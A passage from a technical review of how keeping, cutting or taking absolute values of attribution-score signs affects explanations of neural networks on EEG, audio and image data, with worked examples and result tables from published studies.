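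Data with known answers give another reason to be cautious about all these tests. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid a pattern at a random position in 150 steps of noise. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. They trained two kinds of network on eight such datasets and explained the networks' predictions with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a method that removes one feature at a time. They compared a removal test, which also measures the difference between the two removal orders, with a direct measure of how well the scores located the pattern.

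The two measures correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations. As with the logic gates, this may be partly because a network need not use the whole pattern. But a higher ABC for signed or absolute scores is not by itself evidence that those scores point to the features that distinguish the classes.

### Signed and absolute scores on images

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, made the comparison that Hsieh and colleagues left out. For the signed scores, they multiplied the gradient or SmoothGrad by the input to get the sign of each contribution, then summed the colour channels. Integrated Gradients didn't need this multiplication. For the unsigned scores, they took absolute values before summing the channels.

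They replaced pixels with zeros in both orders and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted class's logit. They tested ordinary networks and networks also trained on images with randomly zeroed pixels and squares. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients, with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±1.0.

| Dataset | Training | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | Ordinary | 11.6 | 22.6 |
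| Food101 | With masked images | 67.7 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 14.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With masked images | 59.6 | 34.9 |

Absolute scores do better on the ordinary networks, but signed scores do much better on networks trained on masked images. On ImageNet, signed Integrated Gradients also did better after such training, scoring 61.8 against 29.2 for the absolute version. An exception is SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, which scored 30.3 with signs and 23.7 without on the ordinary Food101 network.

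In the ordinary networks, the logit fell immediately when the pixels with the most negative scores were removed first. In the networks trained on masked images, it rose at first, and the rise coincided with the removal of pixels with negative scores, as the first-order formula predicts for zeroing. Brocki and Chung conclude that zeros disturb an ordinary network so much that they hide the benefit of removing evidence against the class. The same may be true of the waveform models in Hsieh and colleagues' study.

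The improvement may not come only from a better test, because training on masked images produces a different network, whose signed scores may be more accurate. The measure also favours signed scores, because a logit can rise above its starting value. It rewards a signed ranking for finding evidence against the class, while an absolute ranking mixes that evidence with evidence for the class. Training on masked images also slightly lowered classification accuracy, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

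Medical images gave the opposite result. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether a patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels look brighter on a scan. The network was 99.4% accurate. They measured the area between the two removal curves using accuracy and multiplied it by ten.

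| Method | Original scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Taking absolute values improved every method that produces negative scores. With the original scores, accuracy fell quickly even when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. Brocki and colleagues infer that pixels with negative scores were evidence for the correct prediction. They suggest that Integrated Gradients may predict signs poorly on complex models, as Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3.

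The way pixels were masked could also explain the result. Brocki and colleagues replaced pixels with 0 in scans with the contrast agent and with 1 in scans without it, to remove any evidence of the correct answer. Integrated Gradients used a black baseline for both. To first order, a pixel with value x and gradient g contributes xg relative to black, but replacing it with 1 changes the output by (1 − x)g. If x is between 0 and 1, these have the same sign, so removing a pixel with a positive score raises the output instead of lowering it. In scans without the contrast agent, signed scores therefore do better on the test if their signs are the opposite of those Integrated Gradients is meant to produce. If the two groups of scans offset each other, correct signed scores could get a result of 0.0.

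## What taking the absolute value does to EEG and audio signals

Absolute scores did worse than signed ones on EEG frequency bands in Hsieh and colleagues' adversarial masking tests, probably because taking the absolute value of a wave doubles its frequency. But the sign of a score at a single moment of a wave is hard to interpret, and many EEG studies drop it.

### Why the sign is hard to read in a wave

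Suppose a model measures how strongly a 10 Hz rhythm (ten cycles a second) is present in an EEG channel, whatever its timing. It multiplies the signal by a 10 Hz cosine wave and by a 10 Hz sine wave, sums each set of products, and adds the squares of the two sums. If the signal is a 10 Hz wave, the gradient at each moment is proportional to the signal. The gradient is positive at every crest and negative at every trough, so it changes sign 20 times a second even though the model uses one steady rhythm.

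These signs are correct, because raising a crest and deepening a trough both make the rhythm stronger. But a signed ranking puts the crests at the top and the troughs at the bottom, even though the model relies on them equally. Gradient × input avoids this problem here because it is proportional to the square of the signal, so crests and troughs both get positive scores.

Contributions can also alternate in sign if the model expects the wave at a particular time. Suppose the weights of a linear model follow cos θ, where θ completes ten cycles a second, and the signal is cos(θ + φ), where φ is the mismatch in timing. The contribution at each moment is

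cos θ × cos(θ + φ) = ½ cos φ + ½ cos(2θ + φ)

| Mismatch | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One eighth of a cycle | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| One quarter of a cycle | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half a cycle | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a phase mismatch of an eighth of a cycle, the contributions at some moments are negative even though the wave as a whole raises the output. Averaging the signed contributions over a whole cycle gives the right sign.

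Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, averaged signed scores over time to get a score for each EEG channel. They compared seven attribution methods on two convolutional networks, using recordings of imagined movement, reactions to errors and drowsy driving. To test the scores, they set short stretches of signal or whole channels to zero and correlated the change in output with the scores of the removed part. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT had median correlations between 0.4 and 1. The gradient and two of its variants had medians mostly around 0, no better than random scores.

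Contributions do better than gradients in removal tests whether or not the sign is kept, so this result is not evidence that signed scores are better than absolute ones. Cui and colleagues also found that the signed contributions were wrong for some recordings. In one example, removing the channel with the highest contribution raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.98.

### How the absolute value doubles a frequency

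The second half of each cycle of a sine wave is an upside-down copy of the first half. The absolute value turns it the right way up, so the pattern repeats twice as often. The exact result is a constant plus waves at even multiples of the original frequency:

|sin θ| = 2/π − (4/π) × (cos 2θ / 3 + cos 4θ / 15 + cos 6θ / 35 + …)

The constant, 2/π, is the average height of the wave after the absolute value turns its troughs into crests. The original frequency disappears because its contribution from the first half of each cycle cancels its contribution from the second half.

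The cutoff, which sets the negative values of a score s to zero, has a milder effect. It gives (s + |s|)/2, which is half the original wave plus half its absolute value. The table shows the strength of each frequency after each operation on a 10 Hz wave with a height of 1.

| Frequency | Signed | Cutoff | Absolute | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.5 |
| 10 Hz | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
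| 20 Hz | 0 | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.5 |
| 40 Hz | 0 | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0 |

After the cutoff, 10 Hz is still the strongest frequency apart from the constant, but taking absolute values or squares makes 20 Hz the strongest. In EEG, this moves the strongest frequency from the alpha range, roughly 8 to 13 Hz, to the faster beta range. Cui and colleagues describe bursts of alpha rhythm as the most notable EEG feature of drowsiness and associate beta rhythm with wakefulness, so a model that correctly detects drowsiness from alpha waves could appear to be using a sign of alertness. In a sound wave, doubling the frequency raises a tone by an octave.

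Multiplying the gradient by the input can double the frequency even if the scores keep their signs, because the formula for the mismatched wave contains cos(2θ + φ). Hsieh and colleagues' results for frequency bands are consistent with this doubling. Under adversarial masking, the signed gradient and SmoothGrad scored 0.258 and 0.250, while signed gradient × input and Integrated Gradients scored only 0.155 and 0.154, close to the absolute versions' scores of 0.128 to 0.147. The standard deviations are around 0.1, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

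Hsieh and colleagues illustrate the frequency doubling with a 10 Hz wave of scores, whose absolute value has a dominant component near 20 Hz. They add that not every unsigned map is distorted this way. Scores that vary between 1 and 3, for example, never cross zero, so taking the absolute value leaves them unchanged.

They also tried to correct for the doubling on recordings of people watching flickering lights, where the brain's response follows the flicker rate. When a frequency scored high on an absolute map, they applied the adversarial change at half that frequency. This improved the results for the absolute versions of all four methods. A useful check would be to apply the same shift to the signed gradient, where it should make the results worse.

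Hsieh and colleagues call the correction a diagnostic, not a complete solution, because real EEG mixes many frequencies. Suppose a map contains waves at 10 and 12 Hz. Squaring it produces a constant and waves at 2, 20, 22 and 24 Hz. Halving these frequencies gives 1, 10, 11 and 12 Hz, but the original map had no waves at 1 or 11 Hz. Taking the absolute value creates the same kinds of false frequencies as squaring, and more of them.

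### Why the order of operations matters

The Fourier transform breaks a signal down into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its timing). Turning a wave upside down shifts its phase by half a cycle but leaves its amplitude unchanged. Researchers can therefore remove the sign without moving any frequency by transforming the gradient first and then keeping only the amplitudes. A gradient that alternates at 10 Hz still has its peak at 10 Hz. Taking the absolute value first distorts the signal, so the transform finds 20 Hz instead.

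The amplitudes of the gradient show which frequencies the output is sensitive to. They don't show whether a rhythm in the recording raised or lowered the output. To find that out, one can transform the gradient and the input separately and then multiply them frequency by frequency. If Gₖ and Xₖ are the amplitudes of the gradient and the input at frequency k, and φₖ is the difference between their phases, the average contribution of that frequency is

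Cₖ = ½ × Gₖ × Xₖ × cos φₖ

For the 10 Hz example, this gives ½ cos φ at 10 Hz and nothing at 20 Hz. (The constant part of the signal and the highest frequency in a sampled recording need a factor of 1 instead of ½.) The contributions from all frequencies add up to the average of gradient × input over time, so the calculation changes only how that total is divided. A positive value now means that the rhythm as a whole raises the output, to the extent that gradient × input is accurate.

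The order also matters for future work on EEG. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest converting LRP scores into frequencies, because EEG experts are used to analysing recordings that way. Their LRP scores for the transformer layers come from a modified form of gradient × input, so applying a Fourier transform to the finished scores could show a 10 Hz rhythm at 20 Hz, even without taking an absolute value.

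Another solution is to change one frequency band of the recording at a time. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) does this to measure how much each standard EEG rhythm contributes to a prediction. Integrated Gradients can do the same if its baseline is the recording with one band filtered out. By completeness, the signed scores then add up over time to the change in output from restoring that band. The scores may still pulse at twice the rhythm's frequency, but this doesn't affect their sum. If the absolute values were summed instead, the total would no longer measure the change in output.

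### How EEG studies treat the sign

Most of the studies below drop the sign, then average over time to find where a model uses the signal, or over location to find when. Frequency doubling does little harm to these averages, but dropping the sign causes other problems.

Guo, McHaney and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Neural Distinctiveness of Speech Representations in the Middle-Aged Brain*, recorded EEG from 24 younger and 20 middle-aged adults listening to *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They averaged the brain's responses to each of 31 speech sounds and trained a network to identify the sound from the response. DeepLIFT then gave a positive or negative score to each of 61 electrodes at each of 64 time points. The researchers took absolute values to measure relevance whether the evidence counted for or against a sound. They then standardised each map of scores and averaged the maps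 over sounds and over 20 training runs.

The averaged scores varied less between electrodes in the middle-aged group than in the younger group (a variance of 0.028 versus 0.048). They also peaked later, at a median of 238 milliseconds after the sound began, compared with 160 in the younger group. Guo and colleagues conclude that speech processing in middle age relies on a broader and slower network.

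Noise in the scores could also contribute to the flatter maps. If an uninformative electrode scores +1 in half of the repetitions and −1 in the other half, its signed average is 0 but its absolute average is 1. An electrode that always scores +3 averages 3 either way, so taking the absolute value narrows the gap between the two electrodes from 3 to 2. A less accurate network may well produce noisier scores, and the network identified 7.5% of sounds correctly for the middle-aged group, compared with 11.7% for the younger group and 3.2% expected from guessing. Signed averages would not easily fix this, because real evidence for one sound may be evidence against another and would also cancel.

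In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) used absolute scores to check whether EEG foundation models (models trained on large collections of recordings and then adapted to particular tasks) rely on signals from plausible parts of the brain. They averaged the scores over time and over recordings that the model had classified correctly with high confidence. The maps often highlighted central electrodes for movement and electrodes at the back of the head for responses to visual stimuli, as neuroscience would predict. As Širca and colleagues say, the maps cannot show whether the evidence supports or opposes the prediction, but this is a reasonable limitation for a test of location.

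Losing the sign matters more when researchers want to explain mistakes. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify sleep stages from brain activity (EEG), eye movements (EOG) and muscle activity (EMG). They interpreted negative LRP scores as support for a stage other than the predicted one. But to compare the three signals, they calculated each signal's share of the total absolute score.

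Suppose the EEG has scores of +2 and −1.5, the EOG has a score of +0.5 and the EMG has no effect. The EEG and the EOG each add a net 0.5 to the output. But the EEG has 87.5% of the total absolute score, because the model responds strongly to it in both directions, and 80% of the total positive score.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a version of LRP that passes back only positive scores, and compared it with two versions that keep both signs until the final calculation. All three ranked the EEG first for the two deeper stages of sleep. For REM sleep, only one of the versions with both signs ranked the signals EEG, EOG and then EMG, which was the order found by removing each signal. The other version with both signs did not, so the treatment of negative scores cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

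In one person's recording, muscle activity rose sharply, the network chose the wrong sleep stage, and the EMG's share of the absolute score increased. Ellis and colleagues suggest that muscle activity harmed the network's performance. The absolute share can't confirm this because it leaves out the sign of the EMG scores. Positive scores would mean that muscle activity supported the wrong stage, while negative scores would mean that it opposed that stage but other signals outweighed it.

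Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues dropped the sign for a different reason: some of their LRP maps came out with all the signs reversed. To compare electrodes across 15 training runs, they divided each run's absolute scores by their total and tested which electrodes scored higher than the rest. The test confirmed that a group of electrodes at the centre of the head and P6, towards the back on the right, were important for predicting how excited a person was. P6 and the central group had opposite signs in the signed maps, but the test could not confirm this, and the researchers describe it as a qualitative interpretation.

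Averaging over both classes may have caused some of the reversals. The model has one output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Suppose an electrode contributes +1 when the model predicts high excitement and −1 when it predicts low excitement. If the model predicts high excitement for 52% of recordings, the electrode's average score is +0.04, and if it does so for 48%, the average is −0.04. Two models with the same strategy would then have maps with opposite signs.

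Multiplying each map by the sign of the model's output before averaging would prevent this, because the electrode would score +1 in every recording. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues use this correction in their removal test. They remove the highest-scoring channels first when the output is positive and the lowest-scoring first when it is negative, and count any movement towards the opposite decision as a success.

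In this test, on their best model for left and right hand movements, ranking the channels separately for each recording gave 0.804. A single ranking for all recordings, based on the absolute values of the averaged map, gave 0.393, and a random order gave 0.052. The absolute map therefore identified channels that mattered. The gap between 0.804 and 0.393 doesn't measure how much the sign helps, because the single ranking also ignores differences between recordings.

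*Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* (2026), a study of depression and Parkinson's disease, uses both kinds of score. It describes each EEG recording by brain region, frequency band and time lag. It ranks the regions by the average size of the gradient, then uses signed gradients to show whether the output moves towards "patient" or "healthy" as the value for a band or lag rises. These signs are easier to interpret than those of a raw wave because the model's features already summarise rhythms. According to the study, a positive sign describes the model's decision and does not mean that patients have more activity in that band. The ranking of regions agreed only moderately with the effect of removing each region, with rank correlations of 0.31 for depression and 0.59 for Parkinson's disease.

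### Simulated EEG with known sources

Simulated recordings allow a direct test of attribution methods because researchers choose which signals distinguish the classes. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used them to test twelve methods. They also replaced the network's weights or the training labels with random ones, which should change a useful explanation because the network no longer contains what it had learned. Several methods, including the widely used saliency map, were unreliable in these checks.

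Širca and colleagues report that LRP and gradient × input passed the checks and recovered the known locations. Both methods produce signed contributions, but they also differ from a saliency map in other ways, so their success doesn't show that keeping the sign helps to find a source.

In EEG, taking the absolute value probably matters more for gradients than for contributions, because a source in the brain can produce a positive voltage at one electrode and a negative voltage at another. Suppose the voltages are +1 and −1, and a model detects the source by subtracting the second from the first. The gradients are +1 and −1, so a signed ranking puts the second electrode last even though it picks up the same source. The contributions (gradient times voltage) are both +1, so a signed ranking treats the electrodes equally, as does a ranking by absolute gradient.

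### Scores for speech and other sounds

Taking the absolute value of scores on a spectrogram does not double a tone's frequency. Frequency is one of the axes, so a score at 440 Hz stays at 440 Hz. If the spectrogram records energy on a scale that starts at zero, gradient × input also has the same sign as the gradient, as it does for pixel brightness. The sign then shows whether energy at that frequency and moment supports the class (positive) or opposes it (negative). Many models instead use the logarithm of the energy, which can be negative, so the meaning of the sign again depends on the baseline.

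Positive and negative scores can still cancel when researchers add them up over time to find the important frequencies. Hsieh and colleagues found that absolute SmoothGrad scores gave clearer frequency profiles than signed gradients, and they suggest cancellation as the reason. Pandey and colleagues' TimeSliver keeps separate totals of positive and negative scores for segments of time. Doing the same for the frequencies of a spectrogram could also prevent cancellation, without losing the direction.

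The underlying scores may be unstable whichever total researchers use. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, presented at Interspeech 2025, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues measured how far explanations agree between networks that should behave alike. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 nine times for each of three tasks, which were identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and recognising the action, object and location in a spoken command. The networks were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answers. For each pair of networks, they measured what share of the top 20% of features the two explanations had in common. Two random rankings would have about 20% of those top features in common.

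The study scored three types of input: the waveform, a spectrogram, and the output of the model's first, convolutional layers. To score a spectrogram with a model that reads waveforms, it added a step before the model that converts the spectrogram back into sound. The type of input mattered less than the attribution method. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable, but even its agreement stayed below 50% for most tasks. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random changes to the input, was barely better than chance.

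Summing the scores within each 20-millisecond frame, or averaging them over each word, did not help. This surprised Shen and colleagues, because aggregation should smooth out small differences. They suggest that neighbouring parts of a sound carry much the same information, so each part has a small, noisy effect.

The sign may have made this worse. They aggregated the signed scores without processing them further, and when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, a small change in one can greatly change the total. Reversed signs, as in the EEG maps, would make it worse still. If two maps are identical except that their signs are reversed, they usually share no top-ranked features, even though ranking by absolute score gives the same order for both. Repeating the comparison with absolute scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from the sign.

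Agreement was much higher when Shen and colleagues replaced whole words with silence and measured the effect on the output, but only for the spoken commands. These depend on particular words, whereas clues to a speaker's gender or identity are spread across the whole recording. Agreement was lower for the location in a command than for the action or object, perhaps because several words can indicate the location. Silencing a whole word also avoids adding up thousands of positive and negative scores, because the model itself combines the effects of all the samples in the word.

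## Why image methods often drop the sign, and what is lost

Researchers who explain image classifiers usually want to know where in the picture the evidence is. The sign of a pixel's gradient is often little help, because it only shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. That depends on the colours of the object and its surroundings, which vary between photographs.

### Colour and contrast

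Suppose a model recognises a ball by its contrast with the background. Its output is f = (p − q)², where p is the brightness of the ball and q is the brightness of the background, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Picture | Gradient for ball | Gradient for background | Gradient × input for ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| White ball on black | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Black ball on white | −2 | 2 | 0 |

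The model responds to the ball equally strongly in both pictures, but ranking by signed gradient puts the ball first in one and last in the other. The ball's absolute gradient is 2 in both pictures, and so is the background's, since changing either the ball or the background changes the contrast. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because a black pixel has the value 0 and so always scores 0.

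Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) advised in *SmoothGrad* that the choice between signed and absolute gradients should depend on the dataset. They considered positive gradients informative for MNIST digits, which are always white, but found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They judged this by eye, so their advice concerns how readable a map is more than how faithful it is to the model.

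The practice of dropping the sign goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, where they defined a pixel's importance as the size of its weight, and treated a deep network as roughly linear around one image. The pixels with the largest absolute gradients are then the ones that need to change least to affect the output most. This measures sensitivity, so dropping the sign was consistent with their aim.

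A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, so the channels could not cancel each other out. They used the resulting maps to locate objects without training on marked locations. Their error rate in a 2013 ImageNet challenge was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) follows SmoothGrad in showing absolute values for colour images. Ancona and colleagues, however, left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods because absolute values hide the difference between positive and negative evidence.

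### Grad-CAM's cutoff

Grad-CAM discards only negative values, and for a different reason. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer of a network, which consists of many feature maps. Each feature map Aₖ records how strongly one pattern is present at each location. The method averages the gradient of the class's logit over all locations in a feature map to get a weight αₖ, then computes

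map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and one feature map responds to cats and another to dogs. For the class "cat", the weights might be +1 and −1. The weighted sum is then positive on the left and negative on the right, so the cutoff removes the dog's region from the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues expected negative values to belong mostly to other classes.

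The problem with light and dark objects probably matters less at this depth, because a late feature map can respond to cats of any colour. Activations in these maps are also never negative, so a negative weight means that the pattern's presence counts against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the choice by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true location.

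| Version of Grad-CAM | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Without the cutoff | 74.98 |
| With absolute gradients | 58.19 |

Taking absolute gradients makes every weight positive, so the cutoff removes nothing. This version located objects slightly better than the standard one. But Selvaraju and colleagues warn that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test can't fully measure whether a map separates classes. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, both weights would become 1, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical.

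### Two opposed proposals

*A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes keeping the sign by splitting each saliency map in two. The positive map shows pixels where brightening would raise the predicted class's output, and the negative map shows pixels where darkening would raise it. A pixel can appear in both maps because its red gradient may be positive while its blue gradient is negative.

Two further maps compare gradients across classes. The "active" map keeps a gradient only if it is larger for the predicted class than for any other class, and the "inactive" map keeps it only if it is smaller. Adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't affect this comparison, although it can flip the gradient's sign.

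The tests replaced the top-ranked pixels with black or white and recorded how many predictions stayed the same. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for three of the six networks, and lower is better.

| Replacement | Map | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Imagenette, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Absolute | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Black | Positive | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
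| Black | Active | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| White | Absolute | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| White | Negative | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| White | Inactive | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The maps that use the sign beat the absolute map on all six networks. Comparing classes added little, since the simpler positive and negative maps usually did as well or better. This may be partly because the active and inactive maps run out of pixels after about half the image, so their curves stop falling.

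The design of the test explains much of the advantage over absolute values. Suppose four pixels have a brightness of 0.5 and gradients of 3, 2, −3 and −2, and the test replaces two of them. To first order, the output changes as follows:

| Ranking | Pixels replaced | Replacement | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 and 2 | Black | −2.5 |
| Absolute | 3 and −3 | Black | 0 |
| Absolute | 3 and −3 | Black for 3, white for −3 | −3 |

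Replacing pixels with black suits gradients of one sign, and replacing them with white suits the other, but the absolute map mixes pixels of both signs. If each pixel is replaced with black or white according to the sign of its gradient, the absolute ranking does the most damage. The published results are therefore good evidence that the signs correctly predict the direction of change, but not that the absolute map picks the wrong pixels.

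*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) proposes the opposite. It averages absolute gradients over noisy copies of an image, then reduces the scores of pixels whose gradients vary little between copies, on the assumption that gradients vary most at important pixels. Huang and Liu also modified five existing methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, to compare ways of treating the sign. In the next table, 1.00 means no change from the original method. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels (lower is better), and insertion restores them (higher is better).

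| Gradients used | Deletion: ImageNet-S | Deletion: skin lesions | Deletion: Places365 | Insertion: ImageNet-S | Insertion: skin lesions | Insertion: Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Negative only | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Absolute | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.12 |

Positive gradients did best in every deletion test, and absolute gradients did best in every insertion test. Negative gradients alone were only 2% worse than the original methods at insertion. This fits the retraining experiments, in which models identified birds almost as well from the lowest-scored pixels as from the highest-scored ones. A 2026 comparison also had mixed results, with the restored sign in ERIG helping to locate objects but doing worse when pixels were added or removed.

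Huang and Liu's strongest results are on their own measure, RCAP, which restores the top-ranked pixels and multiplies the class's probability by those pixels' share of the total attribution score. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, their method scored 0.438, compared with 0.107 for SmoothGrad and 0.045 for Integrated Gradients, but it did worse than both on deletion.

RCAP rewards concentrated scores, which Huang and Liu intend as a penalty for visual noise. But scores can become more concentrated without changing the ranking. For example, squaring scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises the top two pixels' share of the total from 70% to 83%. RCAP also assumes scores between 0 and 1. Rescaling a signed map to that range moves its zeros towards the middle, so pixels that the model ignores get a substantial share of the total. This could explain why positive, negative and absolute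 gradients all improved RCAP on ImageNet-S, by 71%, 34% and 100% respectively.

### Dropping signs inside the network

Taking the absolute value of a finished map is a much smaller change than removing signs during the calculation. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested the latter on VGG-16, a convolutional network, in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. For each image, they made one map for the class with the highest output and one for the class with the lowest, and measured the correlation between the two. A high correlation means that the map hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain.

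| Method | Treatment of the sign | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Keeps signs until the final cutoff | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Drops negative gradients before adding feature maps | 0.37 |
| Modified Grad-CAM | Takes absolute values before adding feature maps | 0.69 |
| Gradient | Passes both signs back | 0.44 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Passes only positive signals back | 0.99 |
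| LRP, unmodified rule | Passes both signs back | 0.59 |
| LRP, positive rule | Passes only positive contributions back | 0.99 |

The two methods that pass back only positive signals produced nearly the same map for both classes. Their maps also barely changed when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps still outlined objects convincingly but reflected the image more than the model's decision.

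Positive-only propagation can lose the information about which class is being explained, as a small example shows. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its score to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. Class A starts with scores of (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). After one layer, they have (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After three, they have (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), which are almost the same. If the shares were instead 2 and −1, which also add up to 1, the difference between the classes would grow at every layer.

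Taking the absolute value of a finished gradient doesn't cause this mixing, because the signals kept their signs as they passed through the network. The size of the gradient still depends on all the weights along the way. In a two-class problem, such as the tests on the digits 0 and 1, absolute values do remove the information about which class a map explains, but with more classes the absolute maps can differ between classes.

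Taking absolute values inside the network can be as harmful as a cutoff, or more so, as the modified Grad-CAM shows. The timing of the operation therefore matters as well as its type. Khakzar and colleagues also changed RectGrad, which normally passes back only large positive signals, so that it passed back large signals of either sign. This version uses the absolute value only to decide which signals are large enough, and those signals keep their signs. The correlation between classes fell from 0.99 to 0.72, and the maps became sensitive to the weights again.

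### Tests that randomise the weights

Taking absolute values can also determine whether a method appears to depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A useful map should change, as it should in the similar check on simulated EEG.

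The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, and Guided Backpropagation failed. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high, while the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the input, which is the same for the trained and the random network. The table shows the effect on four pixels under gradient × input.

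| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Random gradient | Trained score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

The absolute scores rank the pixels in the same order for both networks, so their rank correlation is 1, compared with 0.2 for the signed scores.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had raised this objection to an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They blamed its findings on ignoring the signs and on including pixels that score zero only because they match the baseline. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps of the random network and the trained one.

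That reply rebuts the claim that the scores ignore the weights, but the absolute maps can still mislead. When Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, the signs of the scores changed, but the shape of the digit or garment remained clearly visible. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. A low signed correlation doesn't prove that a method is good either, since a map of random numbers would also have one.

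*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) lists taking absolute values among several flaws of the test. Another flaw is that noisy maps appear to change more than smooth ones, which favours gradients. Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

Their second remedy uses the entropy of a histogram of signed scores to measure how much more varied the scores become after full randomisation. This measure keeps the sign but ignores where each score is in the picture, so it can't check whether individual signs are right. No method did best on every task.

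The older procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation" before and after randomisation. The term could mean the correlation between absolute scores or the absolute value of the correlation. Under the second meaning, a map with all its signs reversed would count as unchanged.

### Negative scores for the background

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) noticed that LRP often assigns strong positive and strong negative relevance to the same parts of an object, where they cancel. In their method, *Relative Attributing Propagation* (RAP), the minus sign has a different meaning. RAP first replaces contributions with their absolute values, then subtracts the same amount from every active neuron in a layer, which keeps the total relevance unchanged.

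Suppose four neurons contribute 5, −4, 2 and −1, a total of 2. Their sizes are 5, 4, 2 and 1, a total of 12. In a simplified version of the method, subtracting 2.5 from each restores the total of 2:

| Contribution | Size | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| −4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 |

A neuron that strongly opposed the output now has a positive score, and one that weakly supported it has a negative score. A negative score, shown in blue on RAP's maps, means low influence rather than evidence against the class. The boundary between positive and negative depends on the size of the shift.

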